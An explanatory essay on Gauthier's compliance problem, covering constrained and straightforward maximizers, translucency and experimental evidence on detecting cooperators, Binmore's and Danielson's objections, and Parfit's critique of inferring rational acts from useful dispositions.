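# Gauthier's compliance problem: why keep an agreement once defection pays?

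## The compliance problem and the constrained maximizer

In moral philosophy and decision theory (the study of rational choice), the compliance problem is to explain why it is rational to keep an agreement that it was rational to make, once breaking it would serve one better. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier worked on the problem for decades and gave his fullest answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argues there that a rational person would become a "constrained maximizer", someone who keeps fair agreements with others disposed to do the same.

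Suppose Ada and Ben grow apples on neighbouring farms, and each needs a second pair of hands at harvest. Ben's fruit ripens first, so they agree that Ada will help him in September and he will help her in October. Ada does her part. By October Ben's apples are in the barn, he is about to sell the farm and move abroad, and nobody but Ada knows what he promised. He would gain nothing by spending a week picking her apples. Ben had a good reason to make the agreement, since half his crop would have rotted without it. The compliance problem is whether he has any reason to keep it.

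### One game and its payoffs

The usual model for such cases is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For Ada and Ben, cooperating means doing their share of the picking. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only your payoffs.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
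|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2/3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 1 | 1/3 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how far an outcome satisfies a person's own preferences, whether selfish or generous. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, his Tanner Lectures at Stanford, Gauthier (1983) compares such a scale to temperature: the zero and the unit are arbitrary, but the unit stays constant once chosen. Assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst is therefore a convention. Given those endpoints, the 2/3 means that a player would be indifferent between certain mutual cooperation and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of exploiting the other player and a one-third chance of being exploited.

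You do better to defect whatever the other player does, getting 1 instead of 2/3 if they cooperate and 1/3 instead of 0 if they defect. If both players reason this way, each gets 1/3. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. It is also the only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. (An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no alternative would make one person better off without making another worse off.) Letting the players move in turn does not help. In *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Zenzinger reasons backwards from the last move. The second party prefers to cheat once the first has performed. The first party foresees this and does not perform, just as Ada would have stayed on her own farm in September if she had known what sort of man Ben was. Both are left with the 1/3 they started with.

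Larger groups face the same problem. In an example Gauthier adapts from the political theorist Russell Hardin, ten people can each buy one unit of a public good for $5, and every unit is worth $1 to each of the ten. If all ten buy, each comes out $5 ahead. But a buyer recovers only $1 of his own $5, so however many others buy, he is $4 better off keeping his money. If all ten see this, none of them buys, and they all miss out on the $5 gain.

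Given these numbers, two people who always maximize their own utility do badly *together*. Gauthier rightly thinks this is not enough to show that such people defeat themselves, because each can reply that he made the best choice open to him and that the other's choice did the damage. One has to show that an individual's own way of choosing makes him worse off.

For years Gauthier believed that nobody could show this. He had been struggling with Kurt Baier's thesis that moral reasons override self-interest wherever everyone would be harmed if everyone followed self-interest. Then, probably in 1965, the philosopher Howard Sobel sketched the matrix of a Prisoner's Dilemma for him. In "Morality and Advantage" (1967) Gauthier concluded that a person who wants a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one. It seemed to him a paradox that "considerations of advantage could ever of themselves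 justify accepting a real disadvantage". In the 1983 lectures, three years before *Morals by Agreement*, he quotes this conclusion and says flatly that he was wrong.

### Hobbes's Foole

Gauthier separates the bargaining question of which terms rational people would accept from the compliance question of why they would carry out those terms after accepting them. He answers the bargaining question with a rule he calls minimax relative concession, which makes the largest proportional concession that anyone has to make as small as possible. The rule is hardly needed in the game above, because the obvious deal is that both players cooperate. Cooperating gives each player 2/3, while tossing a coin for who gets to exploit whom would give each an expected 1/2. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, deliberately picks a case of this kind so that the terms are settled and only compliance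 is left to explain.

Thomas Hobbes raised the compliance problem in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people without a government would live in a state of war, and that reason would lead them to agree to end it. The plan fails if breaking the agreement is also rational, and in chapter 15 Hobbes gives this objection to a character he calls the Foole. In the passage quoted in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006), the Foole accepts that there are covenants, that people sometimes break them, and that one may call the breach injustice. He asks only whether injustice "may not sometimes stand with that reason" which directs every man to his own good, especially when the gain would put him beyond the reach of other people's blame and power. Ben is nearly in that position in October.

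Hobbes replied that the Foole miscalculates. Nobody survives the state of war without allies, and no alliance will accept a man it knows to be a covenant-breaker, so he risks his life for a passing gain. Once there is a government, fear of the sovereign also deters defection. Zenzinger points out that this reply works by changing the payoffs. Under the threat of exclusion or punishment, the second party prefers to perform, so the situation is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

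Gauthier wants a reason to keep agreements that doesn't depend on changing the payoffs. One of his objections to the sovereign is that enforcement requires sacrifices (for Hobbes, giving up almost all of one's rights), and everybody would do better keeping agreements without it. This objection is not strong on its own because, as Zenzinger observes, Hobbes could deny that any less demanding arrangement is possible. It succeeds only if Gauthier's own alternative works.

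Gauthier's other, deeper objection is that a penalty is only what he calls an external constraint. It changes a person's options, or what they are worth to him, but not the principle by which he chooses, so he cheats once the penalty is removed. Gauthier says that someone who gives up a gain today in order to be trusted tomorrow is likewise just maximizing over a longer period and, in the words of *Morals by Agreement*, "exhibits no real constraint". He therefore does not rest his case on reputation or repeated dealings, but asks about someone who knows that she will face a conflict of this kind only once in her life.

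Sympathy doesn't solve the problem either, because the payoffs already include whatever benevolence the players feel. If Ben were fond enough of Ada to enjoy picking her apples, cheating her would not be worth 1 to him. The Dilemma describes the cases where benevolence is too weak to change the ranking. Gauthier goes further and assumes "non-tuistic" preferences, meaning that each party takes no interest in the other's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* reports Donald Hubin's worry that real people, who do care about each other, may not comply with a bargain struck on the assumption that they don't. It also reports Susan Dimock's reason for keeping the assumption, that others can exploit the people with the most fellow feeling if it counts in the bargain.

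According to Gauthier, Hobbes should have said that keeping an agreement can be rational even when it brings no direct benefit, provided that a person benefits from being *disposed* to keep agreements. Gauthier thinks the Foole escapes refutation as long as he may judge each act by what that act brings him.

### Straightforward and constrained maximizers

Gauthier therefore shifts the question from acts to kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer (SM) is disposed always to choose the act that maximizes their own utility, given what they expect others to do. An SM keeps an agreement when doing so maximizes their utility and otherwise breaks it. The Foole is an SM. On Gauthier's reading, Hobbes is in effect one too, and differs from the Foole only in considering longer-term consequences.

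The alternative depends on joint strategies, which assign an action to every party, as an agreement does. "Ada picks in September, Ben picks in October" is a joint strategy, whereas "pick if it benefits me" is an individual one. A constrained maximizer (CM) is disposed to do their part in certain joint strategies when they expect enough others to do theirs, and otherwise to act as an SM. Gauthier's definition, which Mintoff quotes in full, sets two conditions.

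1. The joint strategy must be beneficial and fair. If everyone followed it, she would expect no less utility than if everyone followed individual strategies, and her utility would come close to what minimax relative concession would give her.
2. She must expect to gain from following it herself, given how likely she thinks the others are to do their part. Her expected utility must exceed what she would get if everyone followed individual strategies.

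The second condition compares a CM's expected payoff from cooperating with 1/3, the payoff of general non-cooperation. If she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating gives her an expected 2*q*/3, so in this game she cooperates when *q* is above one half. Defecting would give her an expected *q* + (1 − *q*)/3, or 1/3 + 2*q*/3, which is always 1/3 more than cooperating. An SM therefore defects every time, while a CM sees the difference just as clearly but does not decide by it. Gauthier insists that she is no cleverer at maximizing than the SM; she "reasons in a different way". Nor is she a dupe, since she defects when she expects her partner to defect.

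Gauthier distinguishes broad compliance, which is keeping any agreement that leaves one better off than no agreement, from narrow compliance, which is keeping only those agreements whose terms are fair or nearly so. He recommends narrow compliance, and he defends the fairness requirement in the first condition without assuming a moral standard. His reason is again how a disposition affects the person who has it. Suppose Ben proposes that Ada cooperate for certain while he uses a lottery that has him cooperate with probability 0.6. Ada's expected utility is then 0.4 and Ben's is 0.8. Ada still gains, because she would get only 1/3 without an agreement, so if she is broadly compliant she accepts and performs. But if Ben can see that she is broadly compliant, he has no reason ever to offer her more. If she is narrowly compliant she refuses, and if Ben can see that, he must offer something close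 to 2/3 each or do without her cooperation. The principle behind this, given in the lectures, is that nobody can expect equally rational people to accept worse terms than the worst she would accept herself.

Narrow compliance leads Ada to turn down a deal that would have helped her, even when the other person really will not improve the offer. The policy benefits her only if people change their offers because they know she will refuse. It also needs an acceptable starting point, since a fair split of gains over a position that one side reached by threats is still a poor deal for the other. Gauthier therefore requires that nobody enter the bargain having made himself better off by making others worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requirement is there to secure compliance.

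### The argument for transparent people

Gauthier asks whether someone who cares only about their own utility would choose to be a CM. He begins with an ideal case in which people are transparent, meaning others can read their dispositions with certainty. Let *r* be the share of CMs in the population, which is also the chance that a random partner is a CM. He considers two opposing arguments.

According to the argument he rejects, the SM wins. When the partner is going to cooperate, the SM exploits him and gets 1 while a CM settles for 2/3. When the partner is going to defect, both get 1/3. The expected utilities are:

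- SM: *r*·1 + (1 − *r*)/3
- CM: *r*·2/3 + (1 − *r*)/3

The SM expects *r*/3 more than the CM whenever there are any CMs. If half the population are CMs, the SM expects 2/3 and the CM 1/2.

The mistake is in the first line. It assumes that a CM cooperates with an SM whom she can see to be an SM, and no CM does that. The chance of meeting cooperation depends on one's own disposition, and the SM forfeits it by being what he is. Once this is corrected, the SM meets defection from everybody:

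- SM: 1/3
- CM: *r*·2/3 + (1 − *r*)/3

The CM's expected payoff is 1/3 + *r*/3. If half the population are CMs, she expects 1/2 and the SM expects 1/3. If there are no other CMs, their expected payoffs are equal, so she never does worse. This is the disadvantage to the individual that was missing earlier. The SM makes the most of every situation he gets into, but his situations are worse because nobody who can recognize his disposition will perform first or cooperate with him.

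The argument compares only two dispositions, so it cannot show that the CM's is the best. It also assumes that dispositions don't change. Zenzinger, following the philosopher Richmond Campbell, imagines a partner who is visibly a CM while you decide whether to cooperate but becomes an SM before acting. The partner gets 1 and you get 0. You would not have cooperated if you had foreseen the switch, so the compliance problem returns.

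The step where two CMs meet and cooperate also has a gap. Mintoff, again with Campbell and others, points out that if I will cooperate only if I expect you to, and you will cooperate only if you expect me to, neither of us can work out from these two facts what the other will do. We may both wait. Defining a CM as someone who cooperates with CMs would end the waiting, but the definition is circular and gives no independent way to recognize one. Campbell proposes looking instead for readiness to return cooperation after the other party has performed. A CM would then be someone who has this trait and cooperates with exactly those she believes to have it. This seems a sensible repair, because it is the trait Ben needs in October, no SM has it, and two people who can see it in each other have no reason to wait.

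Sobel (1993), who drew the matrix for Gauthier, finds fault with both arguments in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*. One of his cases concerns the claim that CMs shut SMs out. The claim holds for pairs, but he describes a three-person Dilemma in which it fails. Row and Column are CMs, and Level is an SM. If Row and Column cooperate while Level defects, they each get 3, and if all three defect, each gets 2. Row and Column know that Level is an SM, but because 3 is more than 2, under Gauthier's second condition they still cooperate, and Level free rides on their cooperation. In groups, then, the definition as written does not always deny an SM the benefits of other people's constraint.

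Sobel also asks why *r* should stay fixed while I choose my disposition. Gauthier treats others' dispositions as given, although the point of the Dilemma is that people's choices respond to one another. If my partner will copy whatever disposition I adopt, constraint gets me 2/3 rather than 1/3, which strengthens the case for it. If he will adopt the opposite disposition, I get 1/3 either way. In a large population of strangers, my disposition hardly changes *r*, so the assumption does little harm. Gauthier defends the assumption by saying that the choice among dispositions is only a heuristic device for showing which one serves a person best. Mintoff doubts that this is enough, because comparing what it is like to *have* each disposition also holds other people's dispositions fixed.

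Even if we grant all of this, the argument only ranks dispositions. Ben would have done well to be someone Ada could see was reliable, because such a person gets his apples in. But in October his apples are already in, and performing is worth 2/3 to him while cheating is worth 1. Nothing so far shows that it is rational for him to go to Ada's farm and start picking. Gauthier holds that if a disposition is rational, so are the choices that flow from it, but that claim needs its own argument.

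## When a disposition to keep agreements pays

The case for becoming a CM assumed that everyone can tell CMs from SMs. In practice, an SM sometimes passes for a CM, and two CMs sometimes fail to recognize each other and miss a chance to cooperate. Gauthier calls people translucent when others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. He works out what each disposition is worth among translucent people, and *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) lays out his argument step by step.

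### Gains and losses among translucent people

The payoff is *u′* (1/3) for mutual defection, *u″* (2/3) for mutual cooperation, 1 for exploiting someone and 0 for being exploited. As before, *r* is the share of CMs. Let *p* be the chance that two CMs who meet recognize each other and cooperate, and let *q* now be the chance that an SM who meets a CM deceives and exploits her.

Everyone starts from *u′*, the payoff when nobody cooperates. A CM meets another CM with probability *r*, and with probability *p* they recognize each other and she gains *u″* − *u′*. She meets an SM with probability 1 − *r*, and with probability *q* he exploits her and she loses the *u′* she would otherwise have had. An SM improves on *u′* only by exploiting a CM, which happens with probability *rq* and brings him 1 instead. The expected utilities are:

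- CM: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*
- SM: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

The CM does better when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

The first term on the right is the ratio of the gain from exploiting someone to the gain from cooperating, which is 2 in this game. The second term accounts for what CMs lose to SMs, which is (1 − *r*)/*r* here. Their sum is 1 + 1/*r*. So even if nearly everybody is a CM, two CMs who meet must be more than twice as likely to recognize each other as a CM who meets an SM is to be exploited.

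Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2.

| Share of CMs | A CM expects | An SM expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.333 | 0.360 |
| 1/3 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 1/2 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| 4/5 | 0.533 | 0.440 |

A person does better as a CM only when more than a third of the population are CMs. If SMs succeed half as often (*q* = 0.1), the threshold falls to a seventh. If they succeed twice as often (*q* = 0.4), a person never does better as a CM, however many others are CMs.

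The very first CM does worst. She has nobody to cooperate with, SMs still sometimes exploit her, and she expects about 0.267 where an SM expects 0.333. Among transparent people, she would have lost nothing. Gauthier's argument therefore gives someone who already lives among many CMs a reason to be one, but it does not explain how the first CMs gain. A partial answer is that *r* is the chance that your partner is a CM, which can be high for members of a small sect who deal mostly with each other, even when CMs are rare in the country at large. But something other than the advantage of constraint has to bring them together.

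### Binmore's objections

The economist Ken Binmore shares Gauthier's aim of basing morals on agreement between self-interested people, but thinks constrained maximization is the wrong way to do it. In *Gauthier and Nash*, Binmore (1988) grants that people would often gain by binding their future conduct. Following Thomas Schelling, he objects that announcing a commitment is different from making one. A commitment needs a mechanism to enforce it, and Gauthier supplies none. Without one, rational people can only make agreements that are equilibria, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

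The objection also applies to narrow compliance, the policy of refusing unfair terms. Binmore describes a game in which Adam makes a demand and Eve can only accept or refuse it. If the demand leaves her more than she would get without a deal, she does better to accept. She can threaten beforehand to refuse less than a fair share, but Adam has no reason to believe her, because she will not want to carry out the threat once he has made his demand. Ada is in Eve's position when she refuses the lottery that would have given her 0.4.

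Gauthier can answer that a settled disposition is the mechanism, and that Adam has a reason to believe Eve if he can see that she has it. Binmore also criticizes this answer. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), he says that game theorists call the idea that people can reliably signal their dispositions the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy". He attributes it to Gauthier and the economist Robert Frank, and replies that any newspaper is full of successful deceit. This is a good reason not to rely on the transparent case. It is a weaker objection to the argument about translucent people, since a *q* of 0.2 already allows SMs to succeed in one attempt out of five. That argument depends on how large *p* is compared with *q*, which can't be learned from newspaper reports of deceit.

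Binmore himself explains cooperation by the fact that people usually play the same game many times. The folk theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium of an indefinitely repeated game if the players punish anyone who defects. Suppose Ada and Ben expect to trade harvest work every year, and each will help until the other fails to, then never again. If Ben cheats, he gains 1/3 this year and loses 1/3 in every later year. He gains nothing overall if he expects at least one more harvest on average, which he does when the chance of another is always at least one half. Neither has to judge the other's character, and both can be SMs. Even people who meet only once can cooperate on this basis if others are watching. As Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2025) note in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, observers can keep track of reputations and help those who help others.

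Sometimes the parties can split a single exchange into many small ones. In an example from Binmore's earlier paper, two criminals want to swap $100 for heroin, and either can walk off at any moment with whatever he is holding. So they hand over the money and the heroin bit by bit, and each handover costs the giver one cent and is worth a dollar to the other. Strictly, this fails too, because the last giver does better to keep his cent, and the backward reasoning that stops a two-move exchange then stops this one at the start. Binmore replies that real people don't care about a cent, and that players who are content to come within a cent of their best payoff can honour the deal to the end. He admits that this clarifies only a small part of the problem. It would not have helped Ada, because Ben's crop was ripe a month before hers, so the two could not have traded help bit by bit.

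Laboratory experiments give this view some support. Binmore reports that slightly more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. He thinks they are following a habit that serves them well in the repeated games of ordinary life. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger described a public goods game to her research assistants among the Orma, an East African people, they recognized it at once as *harambee*, the village collection for things like a new school, in which neighbours punish those who don't pay. According to two surveys that Binmore cites, about 90% of subjects who play public goods games repeatedly with new partners end up contributing nothing, as one would expect if they were slowly learning that nobody will punish them. The theory does less well on the details. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) find that models describe well when people cooperate, but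 have trouble predicting which strategies they use in indefinitely repeated games. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study in which people play against robots, notes that many subjects always defect even where continued cooperation could be an equilibrium.

Repetition doesn't apply to Ben's case, though. On Binmore's view, Ben has no reason to pick Ada's apples, and she made a mistake in September. That conclusion may be correct, but it means the Foole is right about one-off agreements.

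Gauthier replies to the problem of deceit by saying that people can get better at detecting it. In the passage that Esmaeili quotes, he says that constraint can look irrational to someone who is bad at telling sincere partners from insincere ones, but that the irrational thing is "the failure to cultivate or exercise the ability" to tell them apart. This is sound advice for a CM, but an SM has just as good a reason to practise looking sincere. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, discuss the evolutionary version of this contest. If honest signals are merely hard to fake, selection favours any mutation that lets a cheat fake them easily. An endless arms race between deceivers and sceptics could still leave a population with a lot of cooperation and a little exploitation. Researchers can measure how well people detect deceit.

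### Can people tell who will cooperate?

*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes and repeats the classic experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993). Ninety-nine students who had not met before talked in groups of three for half an hour. They knew that each would then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0, in the same proportions as those here. Each student predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

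Sparks and colleagues ran three more studies of this kind and pooled them with the original and two earlier replications. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that he predicts it from someone who defects. A player with no skill scores 1. The three new studies gave 0.90, 2.19 and 4.00, and the pooled figure was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. People can therefore predict to some extent whether someone will cooperate, even when that person has a motive to deceive them.

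An SM always defects, so *q* is the chance that a CM takes an SM for a cooperator. Gauthier's *p* needs an adjustment because he leaves out meetings in which only one of two CMs recognizes the other and cooperates, while the other defects. In this game, cooperating always lowers your own payoff by 1/3 and raises the other player's by 2/3. If those meetings are included, a CM's average gain from meeting another CM is 1/3 times the chance that she recognizes a fellow CM, so that chance can replace *p*.

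An odds ratio of 2.19 then means that players who recognize 80% of cooperators also trust about 65% of defectors. Warier players who recognize only half of the cooperators trust about 31% of defectors. The ratio *p*/*q* is 1.2 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, but Gauthier's argument requires a ratio above 2 even when the population is almost entirely CMs. With the first pair of values and an evenly split population, a CM expects 0.36 and an SM 0.55. The worked example's values of 0.8 and 0.2 would require an odds ratio of 16. Even at 4.00, the highest odds ratio in the three new studies, CMs do better than SMs only under narrow conditions. CMs wary enough to miss half of their fellows would trust a fifth of defectors, and they would expect more than SMs if CMs made up more than two thirds of the population.

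These estimates are rough, and some of the errors make them less favourable to Gauthier. The researchers removed players who openly said they would defect, and whose partners always believed them. Half an hour is also a short time to get to know someone, and Ada may have known Ben for years. There is little evidence on whether knowing someone longer helps, and it is mixed. In one of the replications, the few participants who already knew each other predicted perfectly, but in the first of the new studies such pairs were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance.

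Other errors make the evidence look better for Gauthier than it is. The players predicted a choice, which is an uncertain guide to a disposition, since some of the cooperators may have been willing to cooperate with anyone. Sparks and colleagues also suspect that students at the same university never quite believe that a game will have no later consequences for them. If so, the players were partly detecting the ordinary prudence that Binmore describes.

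Manson and colleagues kept the game secret at first and got a worse result. Their 105 students chatted in threes for ten minutes before learning that they would play a game with payoffs of $9, $6, $3 and $0. They cooperated in 136 of 206 choices. They correctly guessed how a partner had treated them 109 times, about the 108 expected by chance. The totals imply that they expected cooperation from a little under 60% of both cooperators and defectors, which puts *p* and *q* both near 0.6. They seem to have judged others by themselves, since 87% of the guesses matched what the guesser had just done to that partner. This is a harder test than Gauthier needs to pass, because nobody had agreed to anything. The announced games are closer to the situation of a CM, who deals with people who have just made her a promise.

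### Danielson's reciprocal cooperators

Even if dispositions were perfectly visible, the CM's might not be the best one to have. The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson explored this in *Artificial Morality* (1992) with "moral robots", computer programs that play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma in a tournament. Each pair meets only once per game, and each program can recognize the other's strategy before it moves. In *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994), Philipps explains the gap that Danielson found in Gauthier's reasoning. Some players cooperate no matter what the other player does. A CM cooperates with them and gets 2/3, when she could defect and get 1.

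Danielson's reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with partners whose cooperation depends on its own. It therefore cooperates with constrained maximizers (CMs), defects against straightforward maximizers (SMs), and gets the payoff of 1 by exploiting unconditional cooperators. Philipps compares two merchants. One sells at the fair price to everybody, and the other gives that price only to customers who bargain for it. If a fifth of the population cooperates unconditionally, the second merchant earns an average of 1/15 more per meeting than the first.

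Gauthier replied that such an agent is a "moral monster". Danielson answers that the CM's kindness also has bad effects. By helping unconditional cooperators survive, CMs also sustain the SMs who prey on them, whereas reciprocal cooperators drive out both. Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes, and thinks the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed once we imagine real people in place of the rabbits. Gauthier cannot make the same objection, because by his own test a disposition that earns more is better, even if it is monstrous.

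He could say instead that the advantage doesn't last. Reciprocal cooperators get part of their gains from people who lose by dealing with them, and once those people are gone they earn no more than CMs do. Which disposition pays depends on who else is in the population, and later simulations suggest that the population doesn't settle at that point. In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) set different kinds of reciprocal agents against each other and found unstable cycles, as well as hierarchies in which some cooperators exploit others.

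Whether the disposition pays also depends on the game. Philipps describes two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind the same dyke. If both work on it before a storm, neither loses much time. If only one works, the dyke still holds and the other avoids the work, but if neither does, both are ruined. This is a game of Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for everyone. A farmer who is visibly determined never to work leaves his neighbour to choose between doing all the work and being ruined. If she is a CM, she sees that he will not cooperate, falls back on maximizing her utility, and does the work herself. His visible disposition lets him bully her, whereas in a Dilemma a visible disposition helps people who can make credible promises.

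### When each waits for the other

When two reciprocal cooperators meet, Philipps explains, neither can safely cooperate first, because the other would exploit anyone who cooperates regardless. They both defect and get 1/3. Two CMs face a milder deadlock. Philipps thinks one of them can safely go first, because the other will follow. If he is right, a reciprocal cooperator loses 1/3 whenever it meets another reciprocal cooperator, the same amount it gains whenever it meets an unconditional cooperator. It then outscores a CM only while unconditional cooperators outnumber reciprocal cooperators.

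For computer programs, this difficulty is literal. If two programs each decide what to do by running the other to see what it does, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on without end, so neither ever makes a move.

Philipps suggests that two players who follow the same rule should cooperate by default when that rule doesn't settle what to do. A program that can read its partner's code can apply a version of this without predicting anything. It compares the partner's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither owner can gain by replacing his copy with a program that defects, because the code would no longer match and he would get 1/3 instead of 2/3. Cooperation in a single Dilemma is therefore an equilibrium in the choice of programs, so it meets Binmore's requirement. The weakness is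 that the program defects even against a partner whose code differs only by an extra space.

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld's remedy is less brittle. His program cooperates outright with some small probability, say one in a hundred. Otherwise it runs the partner's program against itself and copies the result. When two of these meet, the chain of simulations ends after a hundred steps on average. It ends with one of them cooperating, and every step above copies that. The two programs need not be identical, and one that always defects gets away with it only one time in a hundred. (An unconditional cooperator also gets cooperation in return, so in the dispute over the moral monster this program is on Gauthier's side.)

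Both methods work only if the program that makes the move is the one that the partner read. Ada had no such assurance in September. Even if she had correctly judged that Ben fully intended to help her, he could still reconsider in October.

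## Whether a useful disposition makes the act rational

Even if Ben benefited from being a constrained maximizer in September, Gauthier still has to show that Ben should pick Ada's apples in October. His case rests on the inference that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. On this view, Ben's act can be rational without maximizing his utility, as long as his disposition does maximize it.

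Without the inference from a useful disposition to a rational act, Gauthier has shown only that it is useful to become someone who will later act irrationally. The Foole could agree with that. If he had no easier way to get his apples in, he might take a pill that made him honest, then wish it had worn off by October, when he had to keep his side of the agreement.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier argues that Ben needs the inference in September too. To assure Ada sincerely, he must intend to help her. If he knows that he is rational and that he will have better reason to stay at home in October, he expects to stay at home and cannot sincerely say otherwise. His reasons may weigh differently by then, but that doesn't help, because he can already foresee it. He can therefore give a sincere assurance only if helping Ada really will be rational or if he deceives himself into thinking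 so.

Gauthier concludes that helping is rational. On his account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting both the opportunities it creates and the acts it leads to. An act is rational if such deliberation supports it, even when another act would benefit the agent more at the time.

### Parfit's bomber

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Derek Parfit (2001) argues that it can be irrational to act on a disposition even when it is in our interests to have it and rational to acquire it.

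His main example has two transparent people on a desert island. One has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and he hopes to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other man can stay free only by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and he does so. This disposition is well worth having, because the bomber can see that threats are now useless. But in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other man hands over a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, the man should refuse, even though both of them will die.

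Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, writing in *Morals by Agreement* that "We are unmoved". He later retreated to a weaker principle, on which you should act on a disposition only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. The man facing the bomb no longer has that reason, so Parfit changes the story. In the new version, the man would have died years ago, perhaps by obeying a fatal order, if he had not become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition therefore did make his life go better, and under the weaker principle he must still die rather than give up a coconut. Parfit adds that a rescue party has landed on the beach, so the man would soon be free if he gave in.

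Gauthier could retreat again and say that you should act on a disposition only while having it makes your life go better. That would save the man on the beach, but it would also allow Ben to break his agreement. Being trustworthy served Ben well while Ada was deciding whether to help him, but by October he would do better to lose the trait for a week. Gauthier also can't say that Ben's honesty is too strong for him to overcome. As Parfit points out, that might excuse the man who can't bring himself to part with a coconut, but it wouldn't make it rational for him to die rather than give it up.

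Parfit also answers the argument about sincerity. Even if Ben can't give the assurance without believing that keeping it will be rational, and therefore benefits from believing this, it doesn't follow that the belief is true. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that acting rationally requires being named Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie, the belief would be beneficial but still false.

Gauthier replies that acts differ from beliefs here. A belief is judged by whether it is true, which doesn't depend on how anyone reasons. He denies that acts must meet any similar standard independent of the deliberation that leads to them. Parfit thinks they must, and this is their main disagreement. Gauthier admits that the opposing position is consistent, but objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, since people who deliberate that way do worse by their own standards. Parfit doesn't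 count this as a fault in a theory of rationality, because someone can always reward irrationality.

### When the reward does not depend on the act

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a simpler counterexample. An eccentric offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever somebody shouts "Eureka!" You press it and go home with the money, and then your roommate shouts "Eureka!" It was rational to press the button, but it hardly seems rational to tear out your hair. Carlsmith thinks it matters that the eccentric paid you only for pressing the button, without first predicting whether you would tear out your hair.

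In a case Parfit adapts from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier answered that the mad behaviour is useful, since it convinces the robber. Parfit then supposes that the robber watched him take the drug and knows what it does. The burning now achieves nothing, but it still comes from a useful disposition, so the inference from useful disposition to rational act implies that it is rational.

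In both cases, the disposition would be rewarded even if everyone knew that the act would never follow. Ben's disposition is different because Ada helped him expecting that he would help her. If she had foreseen that he would stay at home, his honesty would have earned him nothing.

Gauthier's 1994 account fits this difference better than the original inference does. It rules out an option if intending to take it would have made your earlier act impossible. Ben could not have sincerely assured Ada while intending to stay at home, so staying at home is ruled out. But you could press the button while fully intending to keep your hair, and the father could swallow the drug hoping to leave his manuscripts alone, so neither of you is committed to anything. Parfit finished his paper in 1994 and does not discuss this change.

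He would probably not have given way, though. He calls the acts that follow from a useful disposition its "unwelcome side-effects". Ada responded in September to what Ben then intended, and nothing he does in October can bring about help that he has already had. (Functional decision theory starts from the thought that a reliable prediction connects the two more closely than this.)

### Promises and threats

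Threats are harder for Gauthier than buttons and drugs, because you can't make a sincere threat without intending to carry it out, which commits you to the later act. In the 1980s he argued that if it is rational to intend nuclear retaliation because the intention makes an attack less likely, then it is also rational to retaliate when the attack comes, even though this would be pointless and suicidal. The philosopher David Lewis agreed that the intention was rational but denied that this made retaliating rational.

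In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier withdraws his defence of retaliation. He notes that a successful assurance has to be honoured, but a successful threat never has to be carried out, so anyone deciding whether to carry out a threat already knows that it failed. He proposes that you should carry out a plan only if you expect to end up better off than if you had never adopted it. This also rules out keeping foolish promises, such as a promise to meet someone tomorrow come what may, made when you had forgotten an important interview.

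In his example of a threat, Ada shares a lane with Carl, whose farm lies further from the road. Carl announces that he will stop helping with repairs, since Ada needs the lane and will mend it anyway. She threatens to let it go to ruin. Suppose sharing the work is worth 1 to her, doing it alone 1/2, and a ruined lane 0. If the threat has a 90% chance of working, making it is worth 0.9 to her, and by the original inference she should make it and carry it out if it fails.

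| | Carry out the plan | Abandon it now | Never have adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben, after Ada has helped him** | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| **Ada, after Carl has ignored her threat** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

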